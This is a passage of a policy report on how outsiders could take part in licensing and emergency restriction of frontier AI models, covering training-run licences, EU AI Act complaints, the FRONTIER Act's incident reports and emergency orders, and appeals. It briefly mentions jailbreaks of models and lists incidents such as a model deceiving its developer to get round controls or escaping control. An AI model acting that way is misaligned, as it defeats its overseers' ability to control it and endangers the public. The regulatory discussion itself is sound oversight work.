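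Competitors can also benefit from local limits on data centres. National Law Review notes that existing data centres may charge higher rents when new ones are harder to build. Their owners could fund campaigns against nearby projects, so local authorities should ask organised objectors who funds them.

All these procedures concern power, water, noise and land. A planning board normally has no authority to refuse a building because of the models a tenant might train there, and it may not know who the tenant is. A resident who fears an AI-assisted cyberattack therefore has to object on other grounds, such as noise from the cooling fans. Giving the board power over models wouldn't help much, since it has no way to assess them and the developer could train the same model in another town.

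### Licences for training runs

Commerce has recently begun to license some uses of chips as well as their sale. From 19 November 2026, a rule requires a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. Kasanmascheff writes that an operator may need a licence even for chips it already has. These licences depend on who the customer is, regardless of which model it wants to train.

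A licence for large training runs would go further, because a developer would need permission before the model existed. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing developers of advanced general-purpose models in 2023, but Congress has not enacted the proposal. According to Lau and colleagues, the November revision of the draft FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump has opposed anything that could hinder the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

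The case for acting before training is that a finished model can cause harm even if nobody releases it, because thieves might steal it or it might misbehave while the developer uses it internally. The case against is that officials would be judging a forecast, though outsiders could help test it if the developer published enough about its plan.

| Publish before training | Give only to the authority |
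|---|---|
| The developer's name and its auditor's | The training data and methods |
| The amount of computation, as a broad range | The exact amount, the number of chips and the start date |
| The dangerous abilities it will test for, and when | The test questions |
| The results that would make it stop | Unreleased results from smaller trial models |
| The security standard for the weights | Where it keeps the weights and who can reach them |

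The computation should be a range because exact figures could reveal when the model will be ready. The length of a training run is roughly:

> total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

Suppose Norvane announces a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. The run will take 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days, and a rival could time its own release accordingly. If Norvane announces only that the run will use between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, the same calculation gives anything from 29 to 289 days. Withholding the number of chips helps less, because a rival may be able to estimate it from the site's power permit. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a 100-megawatt site can run around 50,000 chips.

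Independent evaluators who tested Norvane's last model would probably have the most useful comments. If that model's safeguards failed in Portuguese, the evaluators could ask why the new test plan covers only English. Security specialists could say whether the promised standard would stop a capable thief. A hospital or water company can say which abilities would threaten it and how long it would need to prepare, even though it can't assess a model that doesn't exist yet.

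Norvane's employees would know whether the published plan matches the real one, so they need a confidential way to contact the authority. Rivals that have completed runs of a similar size know what tends to go wrong, but they can't demonstrate a fault in a model that hasn't been trained, so officials would have no test to repeat. The authority should therefore use a rival's warning to add tests to Norvane's plan, and refuse a licence because of it only if the plan fails a published standard. A campaign group that opposes all larger models should make its case when the authority sets the threshold.

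Dividing the licence into stages would let outsiders examine the model during training. Norvane could start training on the basis of its plan, then pause after a tenth of the computation and again halfway through so that vetted outside testers could examine the model. Some abilities may appear only later, or when Norvane adds tools and further training, so the authority would still need to review the finished model.

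A pause that leaves 100,000 chips idle would cost $4.8 million a day if each chip rents for $2 an hour, although Norvane could use some of them for other work. Taking comments on the plan should cause much less delay, because developers prepare large runs months ahead. The authority could publish the plan 60 days before the earliest start date and take comments for the first 30 days. It would not have to disclose when Norvane intends to begin.

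## Complaints, emergency orders and appeals after release

A model can pass every test in a licence review and still have a serious flaw. Suppose it gives dangerous instructions once in every 100,000 conversations. Officials who run 10,000 test conversations have about a 90% chance of missing the flaw. If the public has 10 million conversations with the model each day, the flaw will appear about 100 times a day. Customers or researchers may notice it before the developer does.

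Developers also keep changing their models once they are released, by adding tools or letting customers retrain them, and attackers improve with practice. Amazon's researchers needed two days to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Someone who finds a flaw after release needs a way to make officials look at it. If officials respond by restricting the model, its customers need a way to tell them how the restriction will harm them.

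### Petitions against nuclear licence holders

Under a rule known by its number, 10 CFR 2.206, anyone may ask the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, to modify, suspend or revoke a licence, or to take other enforcement action. Petitioners don't need standing, and it doesn't matter whether they took part in a hearing before the NRC granted the licence. They must say what action they want and give facts to support it. The NRC then follows these steps:

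1. Staff check whether the problem needs immediate action.
2. A review board of NRC staff decides whether to accept the petition, and the petitioner can address the board. It rejects petitions that lack supporting facts or repeat issues the agency has already resolved.
3. If the board accepts the petition, staff investigate and draft a decision. They aim to do this within 120 days of acknowledging the petition.
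4. The petitioner and the licence holder comment on the draft.
5. A senior official grants or denies the request, in whole or in part, and gives written reasons.

The NRC rarely orders what petitioners want. Its inspector general reported in 2017 that the agency had not issued an order in response to any of the 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. One of those petitions came from seven of the NRC's own electrical engineers, who petitioned as private citizens about a power-supply fault that could disable safety equipment at most US reactors. The industry was already working on that fault voluntarily, so the lack of an order doesn't mean nobody acted. But licence holders have little reason to fear petitions that don't lead to orders.

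A petitioner who loses can't appeal to the NRC's commissioners, although the commissioners may review the decision on their own initiative. Petitioners also have little recourse in court, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should generally presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. After the September 11 attacks, the environmental group Riverkeeper asked the NRC to shut the Indian Point plant near New York City until it was better protected. The NRC declined, and in 2004 a federal appeals court dismissed Riverkeeper's case without deciding whether the plant was safe enough.

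An AI authority should copy the open access and the written reasons, but it would need a much shorter deadline. Someone outside the enforcement staff should also be able to send a badly handled petition back to the staff.

### Complaints and alerts under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives outsiders three routes to different authorities. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and products that a model's developer builds on its own model.

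| Route | Who can use it | What they must supply | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a market surveillance authority (Article 85) | Any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has broken the Act | The Act doesn't specify | Take the complaint into account in its supervision, and handle it under its own complaints procedure |
| Complaint about a general-purpose model (Article 89) | Downstream providers, which build AI systems around a model | The developer's point of contact, the facts, the provisions at issue and why the developer has broken them | The Act states no duty to investigate or reply |
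| Alert about a general-purpose model (Article 90) | The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office | The developer's point of contact, the facts and the panel's reasons | It may investigate, after informing a board of national representatives |

A rival developer can complain under Article 85 like anyone else, but it is less clear whether it can use Article 89, which lets downstream providers complain. A downstream provider is typically a software company that builds a product, such as a legal assistant, on somebody else's model. The Act's definition also covers a company that builds a product on its own model, and Article 89 doesn't expressly require complainants to use the model they complain about. A rival with its own chatbot could therefore argue that it qualifies, though the Commission might read the article more narrowly.

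A hospital that only uses a finished product can complain about it under Article 85, but it is not a downstream provider. If the fault lies in the underlying model, the national authority may have to ask the Commission to act, because only the Commission can enforce the duties of general-purpose model developers.

The scientific panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for stricter rules on models with systemic risk. Researchers outside the panel have to persuade its members to send an alert. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The developer has procedural rights before the Commission takes such measures, but the Act doesn't give the complainant any.

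The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By early December no Article 89 complaint or Article 90 alert appears to have become public. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish them, so the Commission may have received some privately. Developers whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which limits what outsiders can complain about. The main duties on high-risk AI systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

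None of the three articles sets a deadline for a decision. EU competition law gives complainants more rights. If the Commission intends to reject a complaint from someone with a legitimate interest, it must explain why and let them respond, and they can challenge the final rejection in court. The AI Act would be more useful to downstream providers if it gave them the same rights, with a deadline short enough to keep up with AI development.

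### Public reports and verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed US proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four other House members on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). One of the four, Scott Peters, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the draft. Outsiders could also comment on the general rules that Commerce would write under the Act, but they would have a much smaller part in decisions about individual models.

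The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. Under section 4(g), this official would have to set up a confidential way for developers and members of the public to report "critical safety incidents". The official "shall review" every developer's report but only "may review" reports from the public, and so could legally leave all the public reports unread.

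The definition of an incident is a bigger limitation. It covers:

- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them
- harm that results from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm is not on the list, so Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would probably not have qualified. The bill has a separate channel for reporting catastrophic risks before they cause harm, but only large developers can use it, and only for their own models. A rival that reported a jailbreak in a competitor's model would be sending officials information the bill doesn't require them to collect. A bill from Representative Deborah Ross might partly fill this gap. It would help people report AI flaws voluntarily and help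 officials track them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

People who report an incident may never learn what happened to their report. The under secretary would send Congress and the president only anonymised, combined information about incidents, once a year from 2028. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports, including those from the public, and could sue a developer that had broken its own reporting duties.

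Congress could fix the review problem at modest cost by making officials read every public report that includes a test their staff can repeat.

The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, an outside assessor licensed by Commerce. This applies to companies that, over three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. If the verifier decides that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours of that decision, however long the assessment took. The secretary must then consider an emergency order but does not have to issue one.

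Verifiers could be a good channel for outsiders' evidence. They can see the developer's internal records, and must file an extra report within seven days of deciding that new information has made an earlier assessment invalid. A rival or researcher could supply that information. But the bill doesn't require verifiers to accept evidence from outsiders, and a verifier hired by Norvane might be slow to act on a complaint from Norvane's competitor. The under secretary could then order an extra assessment, which the bill allows at any time.

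### Emergency orders and who can contest them

Section 8 lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as help with a biological or cyber weapon, or a model escaping its developer's control.

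The secretary first issues a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice beforehand and a chance to respond and fix the problem. The secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent, but must explain why in writing.

A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. If no final order follows, the provisional order ends seven days after the ruling or on day 45, whichever comes first. A developer that asked for a hearing on day 1 would get a ruling by day 31 and could be free of the order by day 38.

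The secretary must make a full written finding to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, so together the two orders could restrict a model for 135 days. The secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding each time, based on the facts at that point.

Courts could hear constitutional claims at any time, but they could not review a provisional order on other grounds until the secretary had issued a final one. The federal district court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was unlawful or arbitrary.

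Section 8 gives customers, rivals and civil society groups no right to be heard at any stage, though the secretary could choose to ask outsiders for their views. Only the developer is entitled to notice, the evidence and a hearing, and only the developer may apply to end the order. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, also mentions a hearing only for the developer.

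This matters because the order can directly affect other companies:

- **Cloud providers.** The order binds anyone who knows about it and acts together with the developer in the restricted activity. A company that hosts the model could face a fine of up to $10 million a day without having had a hearing.
- **Customers with their own versions.** Unless the secretary says otherwise, an order also applies to modified versions of the model. A bank that had retrained a model for its own use could lose it.
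- **Other customers.** The secretary must tell congressional committees about a provisional order within three days, but doesn't have to publish it. A customer might first learn of the order when its software stopped working.
- **Rivals that supplied evidence.** At the hearing, the developer gets all the information that the secretary relied on. That could include a rival's trade secrets, and section 8 doesn't provide for a protective order.

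Customers also depend on the developer to ask for a hearing. Norvane might prefer to fix its model quietly and stay on good terms with officials, even if a few more days without the model would be disastrous for some of its customers.

Section 8 has advantages too. The secretary can restrict particular uses or groups of users, so an order could let hospitals keep their access. The order must state how the developer can get it lifted, and the secretary must lift it if the danger has passed. The section would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. They could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as they did in June. But if they said they were concerned about foreign access instead, they could argue that section 8 did not apply.

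### Other proposals and their status in December 2026

Anthropic has pitched its own draft bill to lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department could not restrict a model on its own under the bill and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do it. The harm thresholds are the same as in the FRONTIER Act, and independent evaluators would also have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a court could halt a model for 45 days.

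Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, since it lost two models because of a letter from a cabinet secretary. The design may also help customers, whether or not Anthropic intended it. Federal courts have established rules for letting outsiders file a brief or ask to join a case, and they normally keep public records. Unless the draft excluded those rules, a customer such as a hospital would know where to go and whom to ask. The drawback is that courts are slow, though federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day when they have to.

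Charlie Bullock, the researcher who had questioned the legal basis of the June order, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would also require developers to protect whistleblowers. Employees are often the first to know about a flaw, so protecting them could give officials more useful evidence than a public reporting form would.

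Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a company could challenge the decision in federal court. In September they were still discussing how much power the government should have, and had not published the bill's text.

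| Proposal | Who can start a restriction | Who can contest it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The commerce secretary, with or without a verifier's referral | The developer, first at a hearing and then in court | It lapses after 45 or 90 days unless the secretary extends it, or the secretary lifts it early |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Presumably the developer, before the judge | The court's halt could last 45 days |
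| Senate plan (September) | The government | The developer, in court | Undecided |

A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would do more for customers after an order. The bill, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the homeland security secretary order a developer to limit or shut down a model after certain incidents. These include unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, much lower thresholds than in the FRONTIER Act. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the developer would have to notify affected users where possible. Officials could also require the developer to move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. Customers would still have no say in the order, but they would be less likely to lose their service suddenly.

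Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that is closer to a deployment licence. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach a vote in December. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only less strict state laws and would expand incident reporting. They mention no new rights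 for customers or other outsiders in emergency cases. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January will have to start again.

House members also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Lau and colleagues write that when an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to assess the cause with help from its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. That could get facts to Congress quickly, but mostly from people the members already know. The caucus could easily add a public address where customers and researchers can send evidence.

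### Appeals by customers and other outsiders

An outsider might want to challenge a restriction, a refusal to restrict, or a decision to release a model or restore access to it. US courts would probably treat each differently.

A customer that lost access to a model because of an emergency order would have the best chance of being allowed to sue. The FRONTIER Act specifies which court may review a final order but not who may sue. Under the general law on federal agencies, people can usually sue if an agency's decision harms them and their interests are of a kind that the statute protects. The government would reply that Congress had only developers in mind, since section 8 expressly lets developers sue over unauthorised restrictions and mentions nobody else. A court could decide either way, so Congress should state in the Act who may sue. Even if customers can sue, they might have to wait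 weeks because of the limit on reviewing provisional orders.

Someone who wanted officials to restrict a model would have little chance in court. Under the bill, the secretary "may" issue an order, and *Heckler v. Chaney* makes judges reluctant to review a decision not to act. People who petition for action against nuclear licence holders have the same problem.

Challenges to a release would often fail for lack of standing. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a challenge to the FDA's relaxed rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. The doctors who sued opposed the drug and did not prescribe it, and the Court found that they had not shown the rules would injure them. A water company with a vulnerable control system would have a stronger claim against the release of Norvane's model, but a judge could call its injury speculative because it would depend on what unknown criminals might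 do.

An AI licensing law could offer a quicker and cheaper appeal inside the government. Within five days of a decision, anyone who had submitted evidence on time could ask an independent reviewer to check whether officials had dealt with it properly. The reviewer would have 10 days to answer and could tell officials to reconsider, but could not restrict or release a model. Anyone specifically affected by the decision could also go to court. The decision should stay in force during either appeal unless a judge suspends it.

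The reviewer should also be able to examine refusals to act. This would give researchers and campaign groups a remedy that the courts generally don't offer, without letting them block a release themselves.

### A timetable for a temporary restriction

Suppose two months after Norvane releases its model, a researcher reports a jailbreak that reliably produces working attacks on water systems. The authority's staff reproduce it in a few hours. The secretary concludes that an attack could come at any time and issues a provisional order without notice.

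The table uses the longest periods the FRONTIER Act allows and assumes Norvane waits until day 10 to ask for a hearing. The right-hand column shows what a better law could add.

| Day | Steps in the FRONTIER Act | Added steps for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves the order, and Norvane turns off the model's ability to write and analyse code | Officials publish what they have restricted and a general description of the danger |
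| 1–3 | Norvane gets a chance to fix the flaw | Customers ask for exemptions, and officials answer urgent requests within 24 hours |
| 10 | Norvane's last day to ask for a hearing | Outsiders' last day to send evidence, limited to two pages plus test results |
| 15 | None | Norvane replies to the outsiders' evidence |
| 20 | The secretary holds the hearing | One representative of customers and one of the water companies speak |
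| 40 | The secretary's last day to rule | The ruling answers the outsiders' main points, and officials publish a summary |
| 45 | The provisional order ends, unless a final order has replaced it | If there is a final order, affected outsiders can challenge it in court |

The added steps come after the order takes effect, so they don't delay the urgent action, and they fit within the Act's existing deadlines. Officials would have more to read, so the evidence needs a page limit and the hearing needs representatives.

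Exemptions are the most urgent step for customers. A hospital might use the model's coding abilities to keep its patient records system running. Officials could let it continue if it can show that only four named engineers have access and that it records everything they ask. If officials can't check those claims within a day, they should refuse temporarily and tell the hospital what further proof they need. Norvane could save time by applying on behalf of a group of similar customers.

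The evidence due on day 10 helps officials decide whether to keep, narrow or lift the order. Water companies can report how many sites remain vulnerable. A rival can say whether the jailbreak works on its own model, but it should disclose whether it is selling a replacement to Norvane's customers. Even if Norvane doesn't ask for a hearing, officials should read this evidence before issuing a final order.

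Norvane might repair the flaw well before the hearing. If it applies on day 6 to have the restriction lifted, the secretary has until day 20 to answer. The researcher who found the jailbreak should get two of those days to try to break the repair, since she knows the original method better than anyone else outside Norvane.
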